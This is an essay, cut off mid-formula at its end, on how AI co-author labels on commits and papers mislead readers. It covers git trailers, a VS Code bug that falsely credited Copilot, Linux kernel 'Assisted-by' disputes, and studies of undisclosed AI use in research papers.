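# When Co-authorship Labels on AI-Assisted Work Mislead

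## What an AI co-author label says and what readers infer from it

An AI label is any visible statement that an AI system took part in a piece of work. It may be a name in the author list, an acknowledgment, a note in the methods section, or a line that a programming tool adds to a commit message. Readers use these labels to decide how far to trust the work and whom to ask when something in it is wrong. People devised most of these forms to credit one another, before the AI systems they now name existed.

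A small change to the Python programming language shows the difficulty. On 30 June 2026 the developer Serhiy Storchaka fixed a crash in turtle, a drawing module that teachers use to introduce beginners to Python. In programs that let the user drag the turtle with the mouse, redrawing the screen made Python process waiting mouse events, which moved the turtle and set off more redraws until the interpreter crashed. Storchaka's fix stops the nested redraws from processing events. The line "Co-authored-by: Claude Opus 4.8" appears below his description of the change, with an email address at Anthropic, which makes the model.

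A Python user who came across the change could not tell what that line meant. In a thread on the project's forum, *Should Claude Code's usage be described in the code/docs somewhere?*, the user pointed out that "co-authored" might mean that the model had found the bug, helped write the code, or both. Storchaka replied that someone had reported the bug earlier and that the AI had then made the whole pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it enters the project). He said that in his routine, the model reads the report and any existing patches, writes a fix with tests, and runs the tests. He reviews and approves the code, then reads the description and all the changes once more before letting the model submit them.

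The person who found the bug is publicly recorded, though not in the trailer. Lingl (2009), in *Some problem with recursion handling*, reported the crash on 17 August 2009, and the number at the head of Storchaka's description leads to that report. In 2011 another user, Peter Wentworth, suggested in the same discussion that new mouse events were interrupting the handling of older ones, and posted a program that demonstrated it. Storchaka's 2026 description gives the same cause. If the model followed the routine and read the report, some of the thinking behind the "co-authored" fix may well be Wentworth's.

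### The forms an AI label takes

The byline, the list of authors under the title, is the most prominent place for a name in a scholarly paper. Everyone on it gets credit for the work and must answer for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks each author to make a substantial contribution, help draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the whole work. The committee keeps AI systems off the byline because of that last condition. It also acknowledges in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* that a byline does not show what each author contributed, which is why some journals now print each person's contributions separately.

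An acknowledgement ranks below the byline and credits people who helped without meeting all four conditions for authorship, for instance by raising money, supervising the group or editing the language. ICMJE wants authors to specify what each person did. It also warns that readers may assume the people acknowledged endorse the conclusions, and it advises editors to require written permission from everyone named.

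The AI-use statement, in which authors say how they used AI, is the only form of label that editors designed for AI systems. Unlike a byline, it has room to describe what the system did. It still goes in existing sections of the paper. Under the ICMJE rules, authors report AI help with writing in the acknowledgements and AI help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section.

Most programmers record their work with git, which stores each set of changes as a "commit". A commit has two fields for names, author and committer. The manual *Pro Git*, as quoted in the discussion *The difference between author and committer ?*, defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. The two can differ because in many projects contributors send in patches and a maintainer applies them. On GitHub, which hosts Python's code,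 the committer may not be a person. Ulbrych's *Skip `turtle` doctests when `_tkinter` is not available* (2026), a later change to the turtle documentation, lists "GitHub" as the committer.

Git has room for only one author per commit. Ayaz (2015), in *co-authoring commits*, asked its developers to allow several, and Junio Hamano, who maintains git, refused. He argued that existing tools would not display a new field until their makers rewrote them, whereas anyone could already see a "trailer", a line at the end of the commit message. In the same exchange, another developer, Theodore Ts'o, worried that people could be named as co-authors without their permission. He said this had happened with drafts at an internet standards body, and the people named were upset because it looked as if they agreed with the result.

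GitHub adopted the co-author trailer in 2018. GitHub's *Commit together with co-authors* presents it as a way to credit people who write code together, each of whom gets the commit in their "contribution graph", a public display of activity on the site. GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019) announced that the site would add some of these trailers automatically. When a maintainer combines the commits of a pull request into one, everyone who authored any of them becomes a co-author of the result, so someone who corrected a single word gets the same trailer as someone who wrote half the code.

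The co-author trailer was already imprecise when AI tools adopted it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, adds one by default. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* listed the option as on in August 2025, and VelvetShark, a site with instructions for turning it off, still described it as the default in November 2026. The line has the same form as a human co-author's. In a list of Python commits from June 2026 at ecosyste.ms, the developer Victor Stinner appears as co-author of one change and Claude Opus 4.8 as co-author of another a few rows away.

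Users can also put the model's name somewhere other than the co-author trailer. Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, switches the trailer off and enters Claude Code as both author and committer. Git allows this because it accepts any text in those fields. In the forum thread about the turtle commit, a Python core developer likewise pointed out that anyone can submit a commit under any name, and that nothing in the commit reliably ties the names to real people or to what they did.

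### Four questions a reader may bring to a label

Someone who sees an AI label may want to know four things about the work. *Origin* is who or what produced a given part. *Extent* is how much of the work the AI produced, and which parts. *Verification* is who checked the finished work, and how. *Accountability* is the duty to answer for the work, correct it and bear the consequences of its faults.

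A reader can learn from the trailer on the turtle commit that Claude had some part in the change, but not whether it helped with the discovery, the diagnosis or the code, how much it did, or whether anyone checked the result. Claude turned out to have done the entire pull request. Storchaka added, however, that some of his other pull requests came out of hard joint work, which could take hours or days of review and polishing, and that he is still better than the model at writing complex regular expressions (patterns for searching text). The forum learned about his reviews because somebody asked.

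*Guidelines for using AI tools*, in the Python Developer's Guide, makes whoever submits a change responsible for its content, with or without AI, and requires them to review the AI's work in detail first. The project announced these rules in June 2026 in *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython* (CPython is the standard version of Python). Disclosing AI use is welcome but optional. Storchaka would have been just as responsible for the turtle fix if he had deleted the trailer.

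One participant in the forum thread concluded from this that the label is useless, arguing that the human author bears all the responsibility, so nobody needs to know how the AI helped. The participant also thought the line looked like product placement. The argument about responsibility works for a reader who only wants to know whom to blame, but a reviewer deciding how closely to read a change has other reasons to ask who wrote it and who has already checked it.

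Git's own developers keep several of these matters apart. Git's *SubmittingPatches*, the instructions for people who contribute to git itself, defines a separate trailer for each of the following:

| Trailer | Meaning in the git project | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authored-by | People exchanged drafts of the change before submitting it | Origin |
| Reported-by | This person found the bug | Origin (of the discovery) |
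| Helped-by | This person suggested ideas but not the precise changes | Origin (of the ideas) |
| Reviewed-by | The reviewer analysed the change in detail and is completely satisfied | Verification |
| Tested-by | This person applied the change and found that it had the desired effect | Verification |
| Signed-off-by | The signer certifies the right to submit the change under the project's licence | Accountability (for the right to submit) |

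By these definitions, "Co-authored-by" fits the turtle commit poorly, since one party wrote the change and the other reviewed it. Lingl would have had his own line. Even this fuller set has no tag for how much each party contributed, perhaps because that rarely mattered enough among human colleagues to need one.

As of September 2026, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbade AI systems from adding "Signed-off-by", which only a human can legally certify, and asked contributors to record any use of a language model on an "Assisted-by" line. Readers could then see separately whether a model was used and who was accountable for the work. By November, the document still banned AI sign-offs but no longer contained the section on "Assisted-by".

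Readers seem to care how much an AI contributed to a work. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 participants short descriptions of imagined reading and writing situations and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI. Participants acting as readers thought disclosure necessary more often than those acting as writers. Across both roles, people were more likely to think it necessary when the writer had put much of the AI's text directly into the final version, and when the writer could not have produced the AI's contribution alone. The writer's effort made no significant difference.

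Readers saw more need for disclosure when the writer let the AI take the lead, but writers, who decide whether to add a label, saw less. These opinions were about hypothetical cases, so they are decent evidence of what readers want to know but weaker evidence of what readers conclude from an actual label.

### Three ways a label can mislead

A label misleads when readers who rely on it end up with less accurate beliefs than if they had never seen it. Vagueness alone doesn't make a label misleading. The user who asked about the turtle commit noticed that the trailer was unclear and didn't guess, so they were no worse informed than before.

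The definition applies to one question at a time. Suppose a reader of the turtle commit starts out thinking it 40% likely that an AI wrote most of the code and 90% likely that a person reviewed it. The reader then sees the trailer, raises the estimate for AI-written code to 80% and, suspecting carelessness, lowers the estimate for human review to 50%. On Storchaka's account an AI did write the code and a person did review it. The reader now has a better belief about extent and a worse one about verification, and got both from the same true line. (The percentages are invented, but the pattern needs only that the reader treats AI involvement as a sign of missing review.)

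A label misleads most simply when it is false, or when it is missing and readers expect one. A missing label misleads through what readers infer from its absence, so the comparison here is with a reader who ignores labels. The core developer who called commit text free-form estimated that more than 90% of their contributions to Python over the past year had passed through Claude Code. Some of those commits have the trailer and others don't, depending on how the computer the developer used that day was configured. A reader who assumes that every unlabelled commit was written by hand will be wrong about some of them. In another thread, *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a member of the Python team who reviews pull requests called that inference naive and advised reviewers to assume that every pull request involves AI tools.

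A label can also be true but so vague that readers have to guess how much the AI contributed. In Storchaka's commits, the same trailer can appear on a change that the model wrote almost alone and on one that he spent days reworking. A reader who takes "co-authored" to mean roughly equal shares will underestimate the model's part in the turtle fix. Others who have read his explanation of that fix may assume the same of his next commit and credit the model with his regular expressions.

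The remaining way a label can mislead is harder to fix, because the label can be both true and precise. The reader draws the wrong conclusion from it, as when the imagined reader above took a statement about the work's origin as evidence that it had been verified. To correct that error, the reader needs to know what Storchaka did, since more detail about what Claude did would not help.

Labels that name only people can also mislead, by leading readers to infer that whoever wrote a page is in charge of it. In February 2026 the developer Ned Batchelder removed author lines from Python's documentation. He explained in the CPython change log that nobody was maintaining the lines and that they "misleadingly indicate individual rather than community ownership".

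## False and missing AI labels on code

In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began naming the company's AI assistant, Copilot, as co-author of commits that Copilot had no part in. The cause was a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor`, introduced in version 1.110. GitHub (2026), a Microsoft subsidiary, listed it among the new features on 6 March as co-author attribution "for commits with AI-generated code". The setting was off by default at first, so only users who turned it on got the co-author trailer.

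In April, Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, submitted a pull request that changed the default from "off" to "all". According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team merged it on 16 April without a release note or any other notice to users. The change turned the setting on, at its broadest value, for everyone who had never touched it. Under "all", any use of AI triggered the trailer, even pressing Tab to accept an inline completion (text suggested as someone types).

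Accounts of the incident disagree about which commits got the trailer. heise online reported early on, in *WTF*, that it appeared only on changes for which the developer had used Copilot, but users reported seeing it on other commits too. One commenter on the pull request, quoted in the FreeBSD forum thread *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, had switched off all the editor's AI features and still got the trailer. Vasyura conceded the point in a reply quoted by TechRadar, writing that the setting "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI". heise online had therefore described the intended behaviour, which a bug kept the editor from following.

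VS Code appended the co-author line after developers had finished the commit and never showed it in the box where they wrote the message, so they had little chance to catch it. One developer discarded a message that Copilot had drafted, wrote a new one by hand, and still found Copilot listed as co-author in the log.

Even when Copilot had contributed, its contribution could be tiny. In the Hacker News thread *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, one user got the trailer after autocomplete changed a single variable name, and another after accepting a typo correction in a changelog. Copilot did supply some of the text, so those trailers weren't exactly false, but few readers would guess that a "co-author" had fixed one typo.

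Vasyura apologised for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. He explained that some customers expect an editor to mark AI-generated code, and that many similar tools already do. Version 1.119 turned the feature off by default again, and the team also corrected the faulty detection. The opposite error remains, because a commit written mostly by Copilot in VS Code now has no trailer unless the user has asked for one.

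The fix couldn't change commits that people had already made. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, including the message, so deleting a line from an old message means replacing that commit and every later one that builds on it. Most people presumably won't bother, but 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request to remove a false Copilot trailer from one commit in a project hosted by 3GPP, a standards body for mobile networks.

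Git accepts whatever names a contributor types, so a trailer can be false even when no software has a bug. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI involvement in security fixes, notes that genuine trailers can also disappear. When a maintainer squashes a pull request into one commit, or rebases it (replays its commits on top of newer code), the original trailers may be missing from the final message.

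GitHub has since started recording which logged-in account uploaded each commit and showing it beside the author and committer, as *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) announced on 12 October. Enterprise customers in the preview can also block uploads in which the committer's email address doesn't belong to that account. GitHub wants to stop an attacker who has broken into a minor account from forging commits in a trusted maintainer's name. Tying each commit to a logged-in account helps with accountability, but it would not have exposed the false Copilot trailers, because the developers who uploaded those commits were who they claimed to be and the new check doesn't cover trailers.

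### Tool defaults and the gap between Claude and Copilot

The VS Code episode suggests that how often a label appears may depend more on the software than on the people using it. This matters when interpreting *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025), which examined how developers credited AI tools in 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025, drawn from 7,393 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). The study classified the commits by the wording of their messages, 29.5% of which explicitly credited an AI tool, as in "generated by Copilot". The rate was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot.

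Kraishan's abstract also reports "widespread AI usage (95.2% of commits)". The percentage is of commits that Kraishan found by searching GitHub for the names of AI tools, so nearly all of them contain such a name. The 95.2% includes 64.8% that only mention a tool, for example because the change adds Copilot support to a program. Some of those may have nothing to do with AI, because the search terms seem to have included "cursor", which is an AI editor but also the ordinary word for the blinking mark on a screen, and "cody", which is a coding assistant and a first name.

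The search also means that the rate for each tool doesn't measure how often its users disclose it. Kraishan writes that Claude users explicitly attribute AI in about 80% of commits, but the data only cover commits that mention Claude. A developer who used Claude or Copilot every day and never named it would not appear in the sample.

Claude's software writes the label and Copilot's mostly didn't, which explains the gap better than the "cultures" that Kraishan says have grown up around the tools. Kraishan suggests that Anthropic's emphasis on transparency has taught Claude users to expect disclosure. But Claude Code adds its trailer by default, whereas VS Code had no setting for a Copilot trailer until March 2026, after Kraishan's data end. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds that agents often write the commit message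 themselves, and that some insert lines such as "Generated by: Claude". Kraishan's classifier matched phrases like "generated by" and "created with", and classed each one as a developer's choice to be explicit.

The marks left by other tools vary just as much. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted 385,668 commits with "Generated by Replit" in the message. Aider, another coding tool, adds "(aider)" after the developer's name in the author field, so a search of commit messages misses it. The same census found this suffix on 25,215 commits by 355 developers.

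Claude commits supply about 71% of the explicit credits in Kraishan's sample. Without those commits, the explicit rate among commits that mention an AI tool falls from 31% to about 12%. The explicit rate also rose over time, from near zero in early 2024 to about 40% in late 2025. Kraishan takes the rise as a sign that developers are settling on a norm of openness, with growing use of Claude as a likely contributor. A change in tools, or in what the search returned, seems a likelier explanation than a change in norms, because the rate went from 6.0% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September.

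Defaults probably explain most of the gap, but nobody can confirm that from this sample. Kraishan reports that Claude's rate held steady "throughout", at 60 to 77%, which would be odd if it depended on Claude Code, which Anthropic released only in 2025. However, "throughout" probably means five months, because the reported correlation of .100 has a p-value of .873, which is what five data points would give. A better test would follow the same developers before and after a default changes, for example around VS Code's April release.

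Kraishan also found that explicit attribution drew "23% more questions", based on comparing 311 pull requests that credit an AI tool with 2,897 that only mention one. On average, 38.4% of the comments in the first group contained a question, compared with 31.2% in the second, which is a small effect. A pull request that only mentions an AI tool, for example because it adds Copilot support, is a poor substitute for one written without AI help, so the comparison doesn't show how reviewers respond to a label. Pull requests involving Claude, the tool with the most explicit credits, had a lower share of questions (21.5%) than those involving Copilot (30.3%).

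### Projects that require a label and projects that forbid it

A trailer can also be missing because the contributor followed the project's rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub for policies on AI contributions. They found 245 and added 36 from well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% explicitly don't require it, and the rest give no guidance on disclosure.

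That is nearly half of the policies but only about 7% of the projects, because the researchers found no AI policy for most popular repositories. The rules are also new. In a separate sample of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 dated from 2026. A reader can't conclude from a missing label on a 2024 commit that the author worked without AI, because the project had probably never asked contributors to label AI use.

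Projects that ask for AI disclosure seldom ask how much the AI did. Hora and colleagues counted 122 requirements about the content of a disclosure. The most common was a description of how the contributor used AI (56), followed by the name of the tool (40). Only 16, or 13%, concerned the extent of AI use. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since a good description would often cover extent too.

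Policies also tend to put the disclosure where later readers won't see it. Of the 105 disclosure locations in these policies, 68 are the pull request description and 28 are the commit message. The description is on GitHub's website, but someone who downloads the code and reads its history usually sees only the commit messages. A contributor can therefore comply fully with a project's policy and still leave a commit unlabelled.

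Some of the rules contradict one another:

| Project | Rule for AI-assisted contributions |
|---|---|
| Apache Kafka (data streaming) | Add "Co-Authored-By", "Generated-by" or a similar trailer |
| RustPython (a version of Python written in Rust) | Add "Assisted-by" with the tool and model version; do not use "Co-authored-by" |
| requests (a Python library for web requests) | Remove any AI co-author line and take ownership of the code |
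| Nextcloud (file sharing) | Declare AI use in the pull request and add "Assisted-by" to each commit |

A developer who leaves Claude Code's default co-author trailer in place follows Kafka's rules but breaks those of RustPython and the requests library. A missing trailer is therefore a lapse in some projects and compliance in others.

Other projects set a threshold for disclosure. Actual Budget, a personal finance program, asks for a note only if AI produced a "significant portion" of the work. The developers of the game engine Godot ask about "substantial" code and presume that anything under 15 lines is trivial. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) cites the database ClickHouse as an example of a project without a disclosure requirement. ClickHouse's maintainers regard AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard.

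Asking contributors directly to disclose AI use seems to have a limited effect. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, scanned 11 quantum computing projects and 8 other scientific Python projects for disclosures made between January and September 2026. The median quantum project disclosed AI use in 0.57% of commits and 0.43% of pull requests, compared with medians of 1.54% of commits and 4.56% of pull requests for the other projects. All eight of the other projects ask about AI in the form contributors fill in when they open a pull request, but only three of the quantum projects do. Asking may well help, but the two groups differ in other ways, and rates varied more within each group than between them.

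Li and colleagues also report a survey of people who work with quantum software, in which 715 of the 917 who answered the question (78%) said they used AI for quantum tasks. Some of them use AI to read papers or learn concepts, and they may not have contributed to any of the 11 projects. The 0.57% is a share of commits and includes only those with an attribution line, so it misses disclosures in ordinary prose. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that almost everyone hides their AI use. Li and colleagues treat the recorded rates as a lower bound on actual use.

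A single person can also greatly affect these rates. In one project, half of the commits from 2026 carry a disclosure, but one maintainer wrote 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosing commits, so the high rate doesn't show that the community has a strong norm of disclosure.

### How much a missing label tells a reader

None of these studies shows what share of AI-assisted commits goes unlabelled, so the following example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 commits, 600 are AI-assisted. Developers label 30% of those 600, and 5% of the 400 human commits get a label by mistake.

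| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Human only | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Before a reader checks for a label, any of these commits has a 60% chance of being AI-assisted. The label is *diagnostic*, meaning that its presence or absence changes that probability. A label raises it to 90% (180 of 200 commits), but a missing label lowers it only to 52.5% (420 of 800), so a reader who assumes that unlabelled commits are human work will be wrong more often than right.

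A label is stronger evidence that a commit is AI-assisted than a missing label is that it isn't. Labels are six times as common on the AI-assisted commits as on the human ones (30% against 5%), but missing labels are only about 1.4 times as common on the human commits (95% against 70%). Labelling would have to become far more common for a missing label to be strong evidence. Even if developers labelled 80% of their AI-assisted commits, an unlabelled commit would still have a 24% chance of being AI-assisted.

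False labels weaken the inference that a labeled commit is AI-assisted. Suppose a bug like the one in VS Code put the trailer on 30% of the human commits. Then 300 commits would carry it, 180 of them AI-assisted. That is 60%, the same share as among all the commits, so the reader would learn nothing from the label.

Researchers who sort commits by their labels have the same problem. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), a study of the software tests that agents write, collected 48,563 commits that named Claude, Cursor or Copilot as author or co-author, and classed the others as "non-agent commits". In the invented example, that method would compare a group that is 90% AI-assisted with one that is 52.5% AI-assisted. If the labels were missing at random, any real difference between AI-assisted and human commits would appear at only 37.5% of its true size. Such comparisons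 probably understate the difference. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to detect agents' commits that have no signature.

### The Linux kernel's dispute over "Assisted-by"

Labels may well not be missing at random, a possibility that came up when Linux kernel developers argued over their disclosure rule in July 2026. It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* that the rule had come in with Linux 7.0. The "Assisted-by" line had to name the tool and the model version.

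Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). He complained that the project's history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies and saw no use for the details. He would have preferred to drop disclosure, because most people outside the core group of contributors didn't bother with it.

Jakub Kicinski (2026), replying on the kernel mailing list, agreed about the advertising and said that he already used a script to strip the tags. His main objection was that inexperienced developers who simply trust the model's output, and whose patches most need a warning, tend to leave the tag off out of shame or because they want full credit. He wrote that this correlation "kills the utility of the tag."

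Suppose that nobody checked half of the 600 AI-assisted commits in the invented example, while all the human ones are fine. If careful and careless developers add labels equally often, 45% of the labelled commits are unchecked and 26% of the unlabelled ones, so a reviewer gains by looking harder at the labelled group. Now suppose that careless developers add only 30 of the 180 correct labels. The proportions become 15% and 34%, and a reviewer who goes by the label looks harder at the safer group. A correlation of this kind could therefore make a label worse than useless as a guide to review, although Kicinski gave no figures and his claim is one maintainer's impression.

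Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another senior kernel developer, wanted to keep the tag. He had no interest in statistics and didn't care what the line said, as long as he could use it to identify patches that needed a different kind of review. If he suspected that someone had left it off, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them". This answers part of Kicinski's objection, since a reviewer can also question the contributor. People who read the code years later usually can't. Jeff Layton went further than Brauner and submitted a patch to abolish the requirement, arguing that the data were flawed and that nobody had a clear purpose for them.

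On 22 July Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* submitted Brauner's shorter line to a wider group for discussion, because he didn't think it was his role to set such a policy alone. He also asked whether the change would be enough to stop maintainers from stripping the tags. Another developer suggested listing the tasks the model had helped with, such as design or tests, though not as part of this change.

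Dropping the model's name matters little if reviewers only want to know when to check code more carefully. It would matter more to someone who later discovered that a particular model made a characteristic mistake and wanted to find the commits made with it. The Linux kernel's document on AI assistants adopted Brauner's shorter line.

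## Why AI use in papers and reports goes undisclosed

Programming tools often add AI labels to code automatically, but researchers have to write a paper's AI-use statement themselves, and in most journals few do. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on authors' use of AI, nearly always requiring disclosure. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements about AI help with writing, and found 76. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% to 0.43% in the two years to the first quarter of 2025. Even in that quarter, they estimated, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

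### Estimating undisclosed use

It is hard to tell from a single abstract whether an AI helped to write it. Language models favour certain words, though, so researchers can estimate how much AI text a large group of abstracts contains. He and Bu used a method that treats the group as a mixture of human and AI writing. If a word has frequency *h* in human abstracts and *a* in AI-written ones, and the AI share of the mixture is α, then its frequency in the whole group should be

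(1 − α)*h* + α*a*.

Suppose that "intricate" makes up 1 in 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 11 in 1,000 in AI-written ones (invented numbers). If it makes up 2.7 in 1,000 in a group of abstracts, the estimated AI share, α, is 17%. He and Bu did this for all adjectives at once, choosing the α that made the observed words most probable. They divided the estimated AI share by the disclosure rate to get their ratio, so the share in early 2025 must have been about 17%.

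That 17% is a share of the mixture, not a count of papers. It would be the same if AI had written a sixth of the abstracts in full or supplied a sixth of the adjectives in every abstract. In the second case, every paper involved AI, and papers that used AI would outnumber those that disclosed it by more than 230 to one. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported that only one in 40 papers suspected of using AI discloses it, but the method doesn't identify individual papers as suspect.

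The estimate could also be too high. He and Bu warn that the method may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the habits of non-native speakers, for AI text. But those habits predate ChatGPT, and the number of typical AI words per paper stayed at about 15 from 2020 to 2022, then passed 30 by 2025. Some of the rise might come from authors who have picked up the models' vocabulary from their reading. Three other detection methods showed similar trends, but two also count words. The third, a commercial detector, agreed less closely with the main estimate (a correlation of 0.66, against 0.94 and 0.98 for the other two).

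The disclosure rate is uncertain because the full-text sample has only 4,513 papers from 2025. At 0.43%, at most about 19 papers disclosed AI use, and five more would have cut the ratio to about 32 to one. The search also missed disclosures made outside the paper. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, a survey of 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals, found that some ask for the disclosure in the cover letter, which readers never see.

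Word counts can't detect AI help with code or data. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, checked economics working papers for disclosures of AI use and for AI-like prose. Only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use had AI-like prose, and about one in eight papers with AI-like prose disclosed any AI use.

Some undisclosed use breaks no rules. A paper published in early 2025 may have been submitted before its journal had a policy, and some policies exempt "light editing". Alex Glynn told Bradford of *The Scientist* that publishers should drop such exemptions because "light editing" has no clear boundary.

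He and Bu also found that AI writing grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy, and concluded that the policies had failed to curb it. But most of the policies allow AI help with writing and only ask authors to disclose it, so growth in use is weak evidence of whether they work, and a better test is whether they increase disclosure. Two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy. That is roughly the share we would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure, assuming that 70% of journals have one and that journals with and without a policy publish similar numbers of papers.

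### What authors disclose when a conference insists

Authors disclose much more when a conference presses them to. For its 2026 edition, the machine-learning conference ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model in both the paper and the submission form, and warned that it could reject papers that broke the rule. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 submissions. At EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that let authors disclose in a checklist instead, 40% of accepted papers had one. Conference pressure is probably not the only reason these figures are so far above 0.43%, since computer scientists may be more at ease with AI tools and these papers are more recent.

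Most of the disclosures concern uses that few readers would worry about. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose AI use) to 5 (always necessary). The tasks that they most wanted to know about are rare in the statements:

| Task | Need to disclose (mean rating) | Share of ICLR 2026 statements | ICLR 2027 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | Required |
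| Translating the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | Required |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | Recommended |
| Editing for readability | under 2.5 | 96.5% | Recommended |

Authors may mostly use AI for editing, or they may use it for much else and report only the most innocent use. Mohapatra and Pruthi lean towards the first explanation. They suggest that editing is both more common and more often disclosed because researchers consider it more acceptable. We can't tell from the statements alone which explanation is right. In Fourie's economics papers, where disclosure is largely voluntary, about four in five disclosures that specify a task report coding, data work or analysis. A rule that requires disclosure of any AI use may simply produce many statements about editing that authors wouldn't otherwise write.

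Some disclosure statements look like a formality. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three paragraphs, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. According to these paragraphs, the model only polished the language and had no part in the ideas. A detector flagged the paragraphs themselves as AI-generated. The statement may still be true of many of the 95 papers, but a reader can't tell which authors thought about it before including it.

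ICLR made the AI-use statement a mandatory section for 2027. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 160 of these sections in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*. They found none that reported working without AI and 24 that described AI doing research largely on its own. AI use may have grown since the year before, but many of the 36% who wrote no statement that year had probably used it too.

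ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* also requires authors to disclose some uses of AI and only encourages them to disclose others, but the two categories overlap. Authors must disclose using AI to "implement methods" but are only encouraged to disclose using it to "create or edit software code", and in machine learning much of the work of implementing methods is writing and editing code.

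The policy comes with a template that closely matches one proposed by Mohapatra and Pruthi. Authors fill in the tasks, and the template supplies sentences confirming that they reviewed all AI-assisted work and take responsibility for the paper. Authors accepted responsibility in only 23% of ICLR statements in 2026, although 71% of the researchers surveyed expected them to. The template will probably raise that share whether or not anyone checks more carefully. It also invites authors to describe their checks, for example by saying that two of them tested the code, and readers would learn more from such details than from the standard wording.

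### Motives for silence

He and Bu suggest that authors may not know the rules, may find them unclear, or may fear that reviewers will doubt their work, but they didn't ask any authors. The fear has some basis, since research cited by Leysen and colleagues found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an author who discloses AI translation also reveals that English is probably not their first language, which could bias reviewers. They suggest hiding such disclosures during review, whereas ICLR now requires them in the paper itself.

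Other authors may think they have nothing to report. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers that suggests some don't disclose AI use because they have decided for themselves that it was appropriate, or because they regard AI as a normal tool.

Writers also see less need for disclosure than readers do. In an experiment, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to imagine themselves as writers or readers. Those in the writer's role had 79.7% lower odds of calling disclosure necessary than those in the reader's role. If half of the readers thought it necessary in some situation, about 17% of the writers would.

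In the statistical model, the gap between readers and writers can vary with how the writer used AI. The 79.7% figure applies only to a writer who let the AI take the lead, made little effort, couldn't have produced the AI's contribution alone, and copied little of its text directly. If the same writer had steered the AI towards a definite goal, the model's coefficients imply that the gap would almost disappear, going from −1.59 to −0.05 in log-odds.

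Fang and colleagues think people may underestimate the AI's share of the work because of a self-serving bias, which leads them to credit good results to their own ability. A 2024 study by Draxler and colleagues, which Fang and colleagues recount, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. It found that people were less likely to acknowledge an AI's contribution to their writing than a human helper's, which Draxler and colleagues called the "AI ghostwriter effect". Participants didn't feel that they owned the AI's text, yet still declared themselves its authors. One reason may be that a human helper, unlike an AI system, has standing to complain about being left out. The study dates from the early years of these tools, and habits may have changed since.

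### Team size and the cost of honesty

Most papers have several authors, and readers of a statement such as "we used AI" can't tell which of them did. Fourie built a model of how this affects the decision to disclose. In the model, one member of a team of *n* authors used AI. If the team discloses this without naming the person, readers assign each author a 1/*n* probability of being the user, so each member of a team of four bears a quarter of the suspicion that a solo author would.

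The model weighs that stigma against the discomfort of hiding something. Each author pays a cost *b* for staying silent, which stands for a sense of honesty or the expectations of the outlet, and this cost doesn't shrink as the team grows. Each also loses *s* times the probability that readers assign to that author having used the AI. Readers may suspect silent papers too. If they think that a silent paper by *n* authors involved AI with probability *r*, each author's expected loss is *sr*/*n* under silence and *s*/*n* after disclosure. An author's net gain from disclosing is therefore

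*b* − (*s*/*n*)(1 − *r*).

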